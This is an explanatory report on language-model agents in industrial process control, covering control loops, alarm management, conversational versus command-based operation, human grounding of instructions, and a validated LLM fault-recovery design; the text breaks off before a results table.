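# Agentic AI in Industrial Process Control: From Command-and-Compliance to Conversational Control

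## How a process plant is controlled and what its operators do

Agentic AI in industrial process control is the use of software built on large language models to help run refineries, chemical works, power stations and water plants. An operator or engineer types a question or goal in ordinary words, and the software looks up plant data, works out a plan and, in some designs, carries it out. This is called conversational control when the person and the software settle on an action over several exchanges. The software sits on top of older control systems that run the plant continuously without using language, and what an agent can do to the plant depends on how those systems work.

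### A single temperature loop

In a simple example of process control, steam flows through a coil to heat a tank of liquid that must stay at 80 °C, and a valve sets how much steam gets through. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint (the target temperature, here 80 °C), calculates a new valve position and sends it to the actuator, the device that moves the valve. The liquid warms, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this chain of sensor, controller and actuator and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor or change physical equipment, as opposed to those in offices.

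Most loops in industry use a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. The formula has one term for each:

u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

Here u is the valve opening, u₀ is the opening the controller started from, and e is the error (the setpoint minus the reading). The three K's are gains, numbers an engineer tunes to suit the particular tank and valve.

If the tank cools to 77 °C, the error is 80 − 77 = 3 degrees. With a proportional gain of 2% of valve travel per degree, the proportional term is 2 × 3 = 6%, so the valve opens from, say, 40% to 46%.

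The proportional term supplies the extra 6% only while the tank is 3 degrees too cold. If colder feed is now entering the tank and the valve must be 46% open to hold 80 °C, the proportional term alone cannot hold it there, because at 80 °C the error is zero and the extra opening disappears. The temperature settles below target instead. The integral term corrects this by adding up the error over time. With an integral gain of 0.5% per degree per minute, 3 degrees of error lasting four minutes adds 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6%, and that 6% remains after the error has gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. If the tank is warming quickly, the term closes the valve a little to reduce overshoot. Many loops omit it because it amplifies measurement noise.

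A PID controller contains no model of the tank. That makes it cheap and widely useful, but it acts on only one measurement. If the sensor reads 3 degrees low, the loop will heat the liquid to 83 °C while the screen shows a steady 80. If the integral gain is set too high, the temperature will swing above and below the setpoint, sometimes by more each time.

### From one loop to a whole plant

A large refinery has thousands of loops. A distributed control system (DCS) links their controllers over a network and brings the readings to operator screens. In the arrangement NIST describes, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to local controllers and collects data from them, while the local controllers make the moment-to-moment adjustments. This division limits how much of the process a single fault can disturb. Loops can also be nested. For example, the temperature controller on the tank might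 pass a setpoint to a second loop that holds the steam flow, instead of moving the steam valve itself.

Advanced process control (APC) is software above these basic controllers that adjusts many setpoints together, usually with a mathematical model of the plant. The model accounts for how parts of the process affect each other. For example, more heat at the bottom of a distillation column changes the pressure, the purity of what comes off the top and the steam bill. The Petromidia refinery, Romania's largest, has had APC on all its units since 2020. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*, operators there no longer adjust temperatures, pressures and flows by hand. They set the product qualities they want, and the software recalculates the unit settings every minute. KMG International, the parent company, credits the system with more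 than $2.5 million in benefits and savings for 2025. This is the company's own figure, and the software's share is hard to isolate because the refinery also received record volumes of crude and sold into a favourable market that year. The change in the operators' job from specifying settings to specifying results is clearer, and it involved no language model.

A plant also has two kinds of protection. The first, an interlock, is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds. For example, a pump's interlock might block a start command while the valve feeding the pump is closed, regardless of who or what sent the command, or why.

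A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is passed. On the tank, a separate logic unit could shut a separate steam valve when a second thermometer reads 95 °C, even if the ordinary controller had failed with its own valve wide open. NIST notes that designers traditionally kept these systems physically separate from the rest of the control system, with no connection between them. Some modern designs let the two communicate, which gives operators more information but makes the separation less complete. The safety functions in these designs must still meet the same international standard, IEC 61511.

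Engineers usually sort this equipment by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the physical process up to the company's offices. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries.

| Level | Name | What sits there |
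|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controllers that close individual loops |
| 2 | Local supervisory | The DCS and the operators' screens |
| 3 | Site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings) and production-management systems |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Office systems, planning, company-wide data analysis |

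The levels also guide network security. NIST advises plants that use the model to set their firewalls so that a device at level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything at levels 2, 1 or 0. In December 2025 CISA placed typical uses of large language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data copied out of the plant, and more traditional predictive models at levels 0 to 3. To change a setpoint, an agent on the business network therefore has to cross a boundary that security engineers deliberately put there.

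### The operator's shift

Process plants are generally run by console operators, who sit at the DCS screens (American refineries often call them board operators), and field operators, who walk the units. Twelve-hour shifts are common. Each shift begins with a spoken and written handover from the outgoing crew. Plocher, Yin and colleagues note in *Effective Shift Handover* that control-room and field operators at refineries both record their activities in shift logs. They write that these logs are "supposed to be" an important part of the handover, which suggests that practice falls short.

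After that the console operator mostly watches. The screens show flows, levels, temperatures and pressures, with trend lines for the past few hours. Now and then the operator changes a setpoint because a different product is scheduled or a laboratory result is off target. When a job has to be done outside, the console operator radios a field operator to open a manual valve, start a pump or check whether a gauge on the pipe matches the number on the screen.

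Talking to colleagues ranks with reading instruments as a core part of the work. The US Labor Department's occupational database scores the importance of each task in a job from 0 to 100. In O*NET OnLine's *Petroleum Pump System Operators, Refinery Operators, and Gaugers*, the top score, 83, goes to signalling other workers by telephone or radio to operate pumps and valves and check temperatures. Monitoring instruments scores 82 and operating control panels 81. The order should not carry much weight, because the gaps are tiny and the entry mixes console and field staff (87% of respondents work outdoors every day). In the same entry, 51% of respondents said a mistake that could not easily be corrected would usually have extremely serious results.

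Central control rooms made it harder for console operators and field operators to talk to each other. *Effective Control Center Design for a Better Operating Environment* (1999), a paper for a refiners' computer conference, points out that these rooms bring together the console operators of different units but separate each of them from the field operators of their own unit. They have to talk by radio and telephone, which is far less efficient than talking face to face, and a console operator who runs several units has less time for each crew.

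Written procedures govern rare or dangerous jobs, especially starting up and shutting down a unit. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 happened during a start-up. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board found that a valve for draining liquid to storage tanks stayed closed for more than three hours, contrary to the start-up procedure. The board attributed the error to human factors including fatigue. Operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

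Engineers call the overall arrangement supervisory control, though the term can also describe one controller directing others, as in the DCS above. Automatic controllers hold the process at its targets, while a person chooses the targets, watches the results and steps in when the automation cannot handle a situation. The operator can, for example, switch a loop to manual and position the valve directly from the console. According to NIST, machines close the loops because people cannot reliably meet the timing that many processes need. NIST also considers human oversight and control essential in most safety-critical operations, and says that in complex systems someone has to judge whether each action serves the larger purpose. This arrangement leaves operators with little to do for long stretches and far too much to do during short periods when something goes wrong.

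### Alarm floods

An alarm is a sound and a flashing message that alert the operator to something needing action, generally because a measurement has passed a set limit. Alarms used to be expensive because each one needed wiring, a light and space on a crowded wall panel, so adding one often meant giving up another. On a DCS, an engineer adds an alarm by typing in a number, and plants accumulated thousands of them.

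Process faults also spread. When a pump stops, the flow behind it falls, a level rises and a temperature drifts, and each crosses its own limit within minutes, setting off an alarm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reproduces the industry's definition of an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Under that definition, the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator has an average of sixty seconds to read each one, work out its cause and respond.

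The usual benchmark for alarm rates comes from EEMUA 191, a guide by a British association of engineering equipment users. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, an operator should get on average no more than one alarm every ten minutes when the plant is steady, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Many hazardous sites would struggle to meet either figure. Human Factors 101 also quotes an account of a plant run by the oil company Esso that routinely had three or four hundred alarms a day, and where investigators once counted 8,500 in one 12-hour shift, or about twelve a minute.

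On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, after staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, investigated, and HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* cites the case as evidence of what poor alarm systems can do. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other causes: a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no proper overview of the process, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. These problems compound one another. An operator who cannot trust a valve indication needs to reason from the other readings, and hours of alarms leave little attention for doing so.

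HSE's remedy is to select alarms more strictly. Every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response, and sound early enough for the operator to carry out that response.

Petromidia recently went through such a clean-up. In July 2026 its control-system supplier, Emerson, said that alarms during normal operation had fallen from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000. Oil & Gas Journal reports that engineers used Emerson's monitoring software to find the alarms that sounded most often, kept switching on and off around a limit, or stayed on permanently. They then checked proposed changes to limits, priorities and suppression rules against plant data.

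Emerson says the result is within the EEMUA guideline, but its figures are for the whole refinery and the guideline is for one operator. Over a 30-day month, 2 million alarms is about 46 a minute across the site, and 50,000 is a little over one a minute, or nearly twelve every ten minutes. That meets the benchmark if the alarms are spread evenly across at least twelve operator positions, but Emerson does not give the number of positions. A monthly count for normal operation also does not show how many alarms now arrive in the first ten minutes of an upset, which is when Milford Haven's operators needed help. Still, if the supplier's count is right, a cut of more than 95% is large.

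### Language models, agents and learned controllers

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into its output, so the same input can produce different responses. By contrast, a PID controller given the same readings and history always produces the same valve position.

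A language model by itself only produces text. A language-model agent is software that uses such a model to interpret a situation, choose steps and carry them out with tools. It might query the historian, search the operating procedures or, where the plant allows it, change a setpoint. CISA's broader term "AI agent" covers any software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and start actions autonomously, whether or not language is involved.

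That broader term could also cover the reinforcement-learning controller, which is very different. It learns by trial and reward, usually in a simulator so that it doesn't make its early mistakes on a real tank. For the 80 °C tank, an engineer might define the reward at each step as minus the square of the error, with a small further penalty for moving the valve. The controller then loses 9 points for the error at 77 °C and 1 point at 79 °C. Over many simulated runs, training adjusts the controller towards the valve movements that lose the fewest points in total. The trained controller is a function that repeatedly takes in readings and outputs valve positions or setpoints, as a PID controller does. Its quality depends heavily on how closely the simulator matched the plant and on whether the reward captured what the engineers wanted.

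An operator can make requests of a language-model agent that a reinforcement-learning controller cannot take. For example, the operator can tell the agent to bring the tank back to 80 °C gently because the steam supply is short today, and can ask why it proposes a particular step, although its explanation may be wrong. If steam is short and neither the reinforcement-learning controller's inputs nor its reward covered that case, an engineer has to change them and retrain the controller, or an operator has to switch the loop to manual.

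## What distinguishes conversational control from command-and-compliance

An operator who wants the tank back at 80 °C can type 80 into the setpoint field. The DCS accepts the number, or rejects it if it is outside a limit an engineer has set. In this command-and-compliance model, a person gives an exact instruction, and the system carries it out as given or refuses it. Conversational control starts from a question or goal, and the operator and the system work out together what to do.

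Neither phrase has a settled meaning in control engineering or human-computer interaction research, so this report uses working definitions of both. The nearest established term is "intent-based outcome specification", from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) explains it as the user describing an outcome and the AI determining how to reach it. The term does not describe the exchange between them. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) lists natural language and turn-taking as the two basic attributes of a conversational interface. It adds that an interface is even more conversational with mixed initiative, where either side can take the lead, for instance when the software asks the user a question.

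The word "control" can mislead here because it has two meanings. *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, like other research on dialogue, uses it to mean leading the conversation, while in a plant it means moving valves. An agent might lead a conversation by asking questions without having permission to change any values.

Five questions separate the two modes.

| Question | Command-and-compliance | Conversational control |
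|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The operator, who need not tell the system what it is | The operator states it, and the exchange may refine it |
| How exact is the instruction? | One controller and one value | A goal or question, possibly incomplete |
| Who chooses the steps? | The operator | The system proposes them, and the operator accepts, changes or rejects them |
| What checks come before action? | Whether the value has the right form and lies within limits | The same, plus whether the interpretation and the plan match what the operator meant |
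| What comes back? | Acceptance or an error, then the plant's readings | A restatement, options, reasons or a question |

The two modes are prone to different errors. If the operator types 88 instead of 80, and 88 is within limits, the DCS heats the tank to 88 °C because it has no information about the operator's goal. An agent that has been given the goal could flag the slip. But if the agent misinterprets the goal, it can send values that serve the wrong goal and are still within limits, so a limit check won't catch them.

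### A crude unit below its target

A crude unit distils crude oil into fractions such as naphtha and diesel. In a demonstration on the website of AspenTech, an industrial software business owned by Emerson, one such unit is running below its target feed rate of 25,000 barrels a day. AspenTech's advanced process control (APC) software, DMC3, controls the unit, and the user can question an AI adviser called AVA. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* describes what happens with and without the adviser.

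Without conversational control, an operator scans the controller's model to find which variables are limiting the feed. Suppose the feed is at 24,200 barrels and the furnace outlet temperature has reached its upper limit of 365 °C. (These figures are invented; the demonstration supplies only the target.) The operator judges that 367 °C is acceptable and types in the new limit. The software accepts it and the feed starts to rise. If the feed stalls at 24,600 because the column pressure has reached its own limit, the operator scans the model again.

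With AVA, the user asks about the shortfall in plain language. AVA takes a snapshot of the controller's current state, runs predictions from it, and simulates changes to one variable after another to get as close as possible to 25,000. It then ranks the scenarios by how close they come. Heiko Claussen, AspenTech's chief technologist for AI, says the answers come from process simulation and the user can trace each option back to the run that produced it. He says a language model asked to explain the controller unaided would be "just making up something".

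The demonstration ends with the ranked list, so it covers only part of conversational control. In a fuller version, the operator might reply that the furnace tubes are due for inspection and the outlet temperature must not change. The agent would repeat the simulations without that variable and propose exact limit changes. Who enters those changes depends on how much authority the plant has given the agent, which can vary without changing the conversation.

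A clear target also doesn't guarantee that the operator is asking the right question. Brian Ashcraft, a central engineering specialist at Dow, points out that a unit that has run well for months may fall short because a heat exchanger is restricting production, an instrument is beginning to plug or the feed quality has shifted. Each cause has different consequences downstream. If the furnace thermometer is reading high, raising the limit may get the feed to 25,000 without correcting the faulty reading. "Don't just blindly make a change to improve the performance of a software application", Ashcraft told the magazine. A list ranked by closeness to the target shows only how to close the gap, so the operator also needs to ask why the unit is falling short.

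### Searching, speaking and setting targets

Several arrangements resemble conversational control but lack some part of it. Staff at Celanese's chemical plant in Clear Lake, Texas, get plant and process data through a language interface built with the Norwegian software company Cognite, according to Chemical Engineering's *The expanding role of AI in process operations*. A user looking up a pump's maintenance history through such an interface may go through several turns of ordinary language without deciding on any action. But Cognite also connects its chat models to agents for troubleshooting and simulation, so the conversation can easily turn to an action, for example when the user asks what to do about the pump.

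Adding voice input does not by itself make control conversational. *Convo* (2020) describes a voice system for writing computer programs in which users had to state each command exactly for the system to understand it. Saying "set the tank temperature to 80" to a system of that kind is still command-and-compliance. *Convo* also sketches a freer version and notes that it would have to detect ambiguity and ask for clarification.

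Giving APC a target comes closest to conversational control, because in both the person sets the goal and the machine chooses the steps. At Petromidia, the goal is the product qualities. The two differ on the other points in the table, since with APC the person enters the target as an exact number in a field and the system returns a set of moves without explaining them.

Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, told Chemical Processing about two operators running the same type of unit under APC. When a belt broke on an air-cooled exchanger, one operator saw that the APC would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He adjusted the model by hand to hold rates steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator, faced with a feed cut, could say only that the APC had done it. Neither operator could describe a problem to the APC in words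 or ask it to explain its actions.

Some designs put a language model between the operator and the controller. Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026) propose one for pharmaceutical manufacturing, where the controller is a model predictive controller, the most common kind of APC. An operator types a request such as "speed up the response" or "avoid overshoot", and the language model translates it into tuning values. This goes beyond entering a target, because the instruction is inexact and the language model picks the numbers. It amounts to conversational control if the operator can see the proposed values and challenge them before they take effect. Otherwise, the language model only makes commands easier to enter.

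### Levels of automation

APC can do more on its own than a chat adviser does, so conversation and automation must be separate scales. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the standard account of automation. It divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each one to a different degree. Decisions and actions are rated on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 3 it narrows the choice to a few options, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

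On this scale, the AVA demonstration automates much of the analysis, reaches about level 3 for the decision, and stays at level 1 for the action. Petromidia's APC, which changes unit settings without human approval, is at level 7 or above for both decision and action. Adding a conversational adviser to an APC would therefore not necessarily make a plant more automated. It might make the plant less automated if operators began to discuss moves that the APC used to make by itself.

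The scale does not measure whether the machine understood the request as the person meant it. At level 5 an operator approves a suggestion, and the level is the same whether the suggestion answers the operator's question or a misreading of it. Jamieson and Skraaning also agree with David Kaber, another human-factors researcher, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that their predictions often don't match practice. The levels are therefore safer to use for describing a design than for predicting how a control-room crew will use it.

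### Common ground and the read-back

The levels leave out how people establish that they have understood each other, which psychologists have studied in conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls this process grounding. One person says something, and the other has to give evidence of having understood it. The utterance joins their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, only when both believe that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. The paper distinguishes a listener who did not notice the utterance, one who noticed it, one who heard it correctly, and one who understood what the speaker meant.

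When people use read-back over a radio, they are grounding. The console operator says "open the bypass two turns", the field operator repeats it, and the console operator confirms. Clark and Brennan call the repetition a verbatim display, and it is common wherever exact wording matters. In a set of calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. In one of Clark and Brennan's transcripts, a man gives his address as number forty-nine, the listener repeats "forty-one", and the man corrects it.

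A field operator can repeat "open the bypass two turns" perfectly and still have a different bypass in mind, so repeating an instruction shows only that the operator heard it. People check that they understood by describing the object another way ("the one behind the exchanger?"), which Clark and Brennan list among the techniques for making sure both speakers mean the same object.

A DCS that displays "80 °C: confirm?" reads the operator's instruction back verbatim. This is nearly sufficient for an exact instruction, which contains everything the system needs, but it is no use for a goal. An agent that repeats "raise the feed to 25,000" does not show which limits it plans to change.

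*A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) describes a design for control-room screens in which the system states how it has interpreted a request and exactly how it will carry it out. It highlights the planned change on the screen and acts only after the user explicitly confirms. The paper presents its control room as a futuristic example, so this is a proposal and not a finding about operators at work.

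Mission command is an older, military version of conversational control. A commander states the intent and leaves subordinates more freedom to choose how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies the idea to military robots and sets conditions for it. The commander must know what the robots can do before issuing the intent, and the robots must then confirm that they have understood it and report their initial plans and counterplans. A read-back only repeats the instruction, so it can't include a counterplan. On the crude unit, a counterplan might propose 24,800 barrels because 25,000 would need a furnace temperature above the limit and 24,800 would not.

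A correct restatement of an instruction is weaker evidence of correct action from a language model than from a colleague. A field operator who paraphrases an instruction correctly will use the same understanding to adjust the valve. A language model produces its restatement and its command to the control system as separate outputs, and the two can disagree. A confirmation screen reduces this risk if it takes the controller's name, the present value and the new value from the command itself.

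The length of a turn matters too. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people using email, faxes or letters tend to ground larger chunks at a time than people who are speaking. The same could easily happen in a typed chat, with an agent setting out eight steps and an operator approving them all with one word. Over the telephone, speakers split long numbers into short groups and wait for the listener to repeat each one. An agent could present a plan the same way, a few steps at a time.

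### "Bring the column back to normal"

Colleagues need very few words to understand each other. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports an experiment in which pairs of people referred to the same figures repeatedly. One pair needed 54 words and six turns for a figure on the first trial, but only four words and two turns by the sixth trial. A console operator who has shared a unit with the same field operator for years can say "bring the column back to normal" and expect the right thing to happen.

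Suppose a pump failure has upset a distillation column, and an operator asks an agent to return it to normal. "Normal" might mean last night's setpoints, products within specification, or a steady column with no alarms. These goals can conflict. If last night's crude was lighter than tonight's, restoring last night's temperatures could put the diesel off specification.

The DCS has no field for such a request, so under command-and-compliance the operator has to resolve the ambiguity before entering a command. An agent can accept the request as worded, and may then pick one meaning and act on it. If it restores last night's setpoints without confirming that this is what the operator meant, that is delegation, which falls outside the definition of conversational control. Conversational control requires both plain language and agreement between the operator and the system on what they will do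 before they do it.

This case complicates the table's first row, which says that the operator sets the goal, because here the operator has only half set it. *Interactive AI Alignment* separates agreement on what the AI should do from agreement on how it should do it. A single number settles most of the "what" for the crude unit, while working out the "what" takes up most of the conversation about the column. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 interactive systems, makes the related point that exchanges that look alike can address quite different problems with the user's intent. An agent may ask a question to fill in a missing number, or to help an operator who has not yet decided what would count as normal.

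A good reply would restate the operator's request as measurable goals, such as bringing the diesel within specification first and then returning the feed to its earlier rate over two hours. Once the operator agrees, a person or a program must still send individual values to the distributed control system (DCS), which accepts or rejects each one. Conversational control therefore still relies on command-and-compliance at the layer below, where the same limits and interlocks apply.

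Asking takes time, though, and an operator with a new alarm every minute can't spend several minutes defining "normal". That operator may do better to put a loop in manual and move the valve. Some meanings are also unavailable to an agent. Strobhar observes that AI systems, like conventional APC, can act only on what they can measure. If the outgoing crew agreed aloud to run the column a little cool because of a suspected leak, but nobody logged it, the agent will not list that among the possible meanings of "normal".

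### Is this a real change?

Suppliers mostly say that conversational AI changes how engineers and operators work. Joe Bastone of Honeywell, quoted in Control's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*, says the company is "completely revolutionizing how we perform many tasks". He gives the example of an engineer who asks in plain words for a fourth boiler's controls to be modelled on the third's. An ABB contributor argues in Smart Industry's *Autonomy is a journey, not a switch* that combining anomaly detection, retrieval of plant records and simulation of proposed actions fundamentally changes the operator's role. An IIoT World report on a discussion with Honeywell and the software company Adlib predicts that control-room operators will be "conversational analysts" by 2028.

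In Processing Magazine's *AI built for the realities of industrial operations* (2026), Sean Saul, who runs Emerson's DeltaV control-system business, calls expert guidance in natural language "paradigm-shifting". Saul expects one-click execution of recommended steps to come next, followed by agents that act on the operator's behalf, but concedes that full autonomous operation "remains elusive" for plants that run around the clock.

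Mark Luciw of ARC Advisory Group, which analyses the automation market, told Chemical Processing that much of what the big vendors sell as AI is predictive analytics and old algorithms under new names. Jonathan Alexander, who manages AI and analytics in manufacturing at the chemical company Albemarle, says that advanced process control (APC) was already doing many of the tasks that people now call AI. He suggests that vendors rebrand because those that refuse lose out on the capital that customers have set aside for AI.

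Alexander thinks the tools are valuable, and old methods can save a lot of money whether or not they are called AI. Albemarle estimates that AI and analytics save it more than $150 million a year, and it runs thousands of models based on principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old.

Luciw and Alexander are partly talking about something different from the suppliers. They are describing the calculations, and they have a strong case there because AVA's ranked list rests on simulation and on a controller model that APC engineers already had. The suppliers' better argument is about the exchange between person and machine. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing interaction with older automation as one-way and interaction with AI systems as two-way. "One-way" is too strong for a DCS, which has always sent back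 readings and alarms, but a DCS could not respond to an objection with a different plan.

Published research supports a change in how people and industrial agents interact, at least in prototypes. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications on industrial agents built on large AI models and compares them with an earlier review of conventional industrial agents. Interaction with people was 37 percentage points more common in the newer systems, and negotiation between agents was 39 points less common. The two reviews chose their papers differently, so these differences are approximate. Three-quarters of the newer systems were at the prototype or early validation stage, and only 9.1% of the publications offered evidence oriented towards deployment. Henkel and colleagues also report that researchers describe language-model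 systems in the vocabulary of older agents that work quite differently, a confusion over names in the opposite direction from Luciw's.

Dow tested AVA on a couple of its DMC3 applications, with what Ashcraft calls mixed results. Dow's DMC3 experts asked AVA about a live application and felt that the answers added little to what they could already see in the web viewer and in AspenWatch, AspenTech's monitoring software. Dow has not released AVA to operators or less experienced support staff, because the cost is "fairly prohibitive" for the value it currently delivers.

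That counts against the claim of a revolution, and it comes from a customer with no product to sell. But the test was small, and Dow has not tried AVA with operators and newer engineers, whom Ashcraft thinks such tools may help most. AVA has also changed since then. Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026) reports Emerson's December 2026 announcement that AVA can now carry out tasks at a user's direction. The new functions are for HYSYS, which engineers use to simulate processes, and PIMS, which refinery planners use to choose crudes and schedules. Operators do not run a crude unit from either program.

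## How a language-model agent turns a request into a control action

After an operator and an agent agree on a goal, software must choose which pumps, valves and setpoints to change, and check that choice before anything moves. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *From Detection to Action* and test it on two simulated plants. They work at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. ABB, which supplies control systems, helps fund the London laboratory.

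In this design, a fault starts the process and no operator takes part, so it is not conversational control. But it includes the components a conversational agent would need behind its interface. The language model's prompt contains the fault report and the aim of returning to a permitted operating state, in place of an operator's goal.

### Which parts use a language model

Vyas and colleagues call each part of the chain an agent, although most of the parts are ordinary programs.

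| Part | What it does | Does it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Compares readings with normal operation and reports the type of fault | No |
| Planning | Chooses a route back to a permitted operating state | Yes |
| Action | Chooses the actuators or setpoints for that route | Yes |
| Simulation | Tries the proposal on a model of the plant that has the same fault | No |
| Validation | Approves or rejects the simulated result by fixed rules | No |
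| Reprompting | Adds the reason for a rejection to the next prompt | Only for failures that have no stock wording |
| Safety system | Takes over if no proposal passes in time | No |

The language model has no direct connection to the plant. Its proposals reach the pumps and valves only after the validation program approves them. In the plant that uses PID loops, the loops keep running throughout this process.

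The monitoring program compares flows, levels, temperatures and actuator positions with their averages and spread in fault-free operation. It treats a reading outside the normal range as a symptom and passes on the fault that the symptom indicates. The trials relied on the optimistic assumption that this diagnosis was correct.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested diagnosis separately on a larger simulated plant with 20 fault scenarios. At the moment of detection, a fixed-rule program ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios, compared with 15 for the language model GPT-5 nano and 18 for GPT-5 mini. Most errors involved faults that look alike early on, such as a restricted vent and a pressure gauge with a false reading.

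### What the model is told about the plant

A language model's training covers what pumps do in general, but not which pump can empty which tank at a particular site. Vyas and colleagues' design supplies such facts through a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. One link might connect a pump to the line it serves, another might connect that line to the operating state that needs it, and a third might connect that state to the conditions for entering it. Many plants can use the same graph vocabulary, but engineers have to fill in the facts for each one.

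When a fault occurs, a prewritten query retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and the program adds it to the prompt. The answer often depends on a chain of relations, from the fault to the route it blocks, then to another route and that route's valves and limits. Searching manuals for a relevant passage would be simpler, but the whole chain may not appear on any one page.

In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) call building the graph the dominant cost of putting such a system into a plant. Engineers have to collect piping diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits, and people still have to review any information that software extracts from the safety-critical documents.

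A model's performance also depends on how it gets its knowledge of the plant. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) compared several ways of supplying that knowledge by giving four models nine reading and diagnosis tasks, using recorded data from an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. On a scale where a full score was about 1, the models averaged 0.78 when the prompt included a text description of the plant, 0.64 when they had to look the knowledge up with query tools, and 0.60 when they had to search the plant's documents for it.

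The largest model, GLM-5.2, did about equally well with the text and with the query tools. A much smaller one, EXAONE-4.5-33B, used the query tools in only 2 of 27 trials. Vyas and colleagues' chain runs the query every time, so the model cannot skip it. Joo and Kim's results suggest that this is a sensible choice for small models.

### A pump failure, step by step

The first of the two simulated plants copies a mixing rig in the Hamburg laboratory. Three tanks fill in turn and then empty in turn into a fourth. A main pump, P101, normally empties them, and a bypass pump, P102, can replace it. The rig follows a state machine, which lists the operating states, the permitted moves between them, and the condition for each move. For example, the rig may leave the state "fill the third tank" only when that tank's high-level sensor has tripped.

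Suppose P101 fails just as the first tank should start to empty.

1. The monitoring program detects that the flow is far too low for this state, and reports a pump failure.
2. A query to the knowledge graph returns the states that the rig can move to from here, with their conditions. One route empties the first tank through the bypass.
3. The language model receives this extract and the fault report, and returns the next state: empty the first tank through the bypass.
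4. A second query fetches the actuators that belong to that state. The language model returns a list, say the tank's outlet valve and P102.
5. The simulation applies the list to a model of the rig in which P101 has failed, and returns the resulting levels, flows and final state.
6. The validation program checks that the rig reached the intended state in the allowed time without breaking an interlock or a limit. If so, the commands go to the rig.

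If the list had also included P101, the validation program should reject it, and the next prompt would include a description of the mistake. After too many rejections or too long a wait, the safety system takes over. When the first tank is empty, the whole sequence repeats for the second.

The language model has a small role here. It picks one of a few routes, which an ordinary path-finding program could also do, and turns a list of actuators into commands. Vyas and colleagues expect the model to complement path-finding, not replace it, when faults are described in prose, several setpoints have to be traded off, operators want reasons, or engineers want to add a new fault by editing the graph instead of redesigning the controller. The mixing-rig experiment barely tests these uses, because the fault is already labelled and the graph already contains the answer.

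### Proposals, checks and second attempts

Vyas and colleagues' tutorial writes the loop in three lines, slightly simplified here:

p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

a ~ π(· | p)

z = V(x, a, K, M)

The first line builds the prompt p from the plant state x, the fault f, the facts R that the query retrieves from the knowledge graph K, and a record h of earlier rejections. In the second line, the language model π proposes an action a. The sign ~ means that a is a random draw from the answers the model might give. In the third line, the validator V checks the proposal using a plant model M and returns a verdict z. The action goes ahead only if z is "accept". Otherwise the program adds the reason for the rejection to h, builds a new prompt, and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

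The validator can work in two ways. The first is a symbolic check, which compares the proposal with the structure of the plant to confirm that the valve exists, that the rig can reach the proposed state from its current one, and that the setpoint is in the permitted range. This takes almost no time and always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but it doesn't test whether the plant can physically carry out the proposal. For example, a reactor setpoint of 60 °C may be within range but unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open.

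A simulation can show this. It runs on a digital twin, a model of the plant kept up to date with plant data, and adds time to every attempt. It can test a proposal only against faults that engineers have already modelled, so it provides no useful check for an entirely new kind of fault.

### Results on the two plants

Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with each of two OpenAI models. The figures below are successful runs out of ten.

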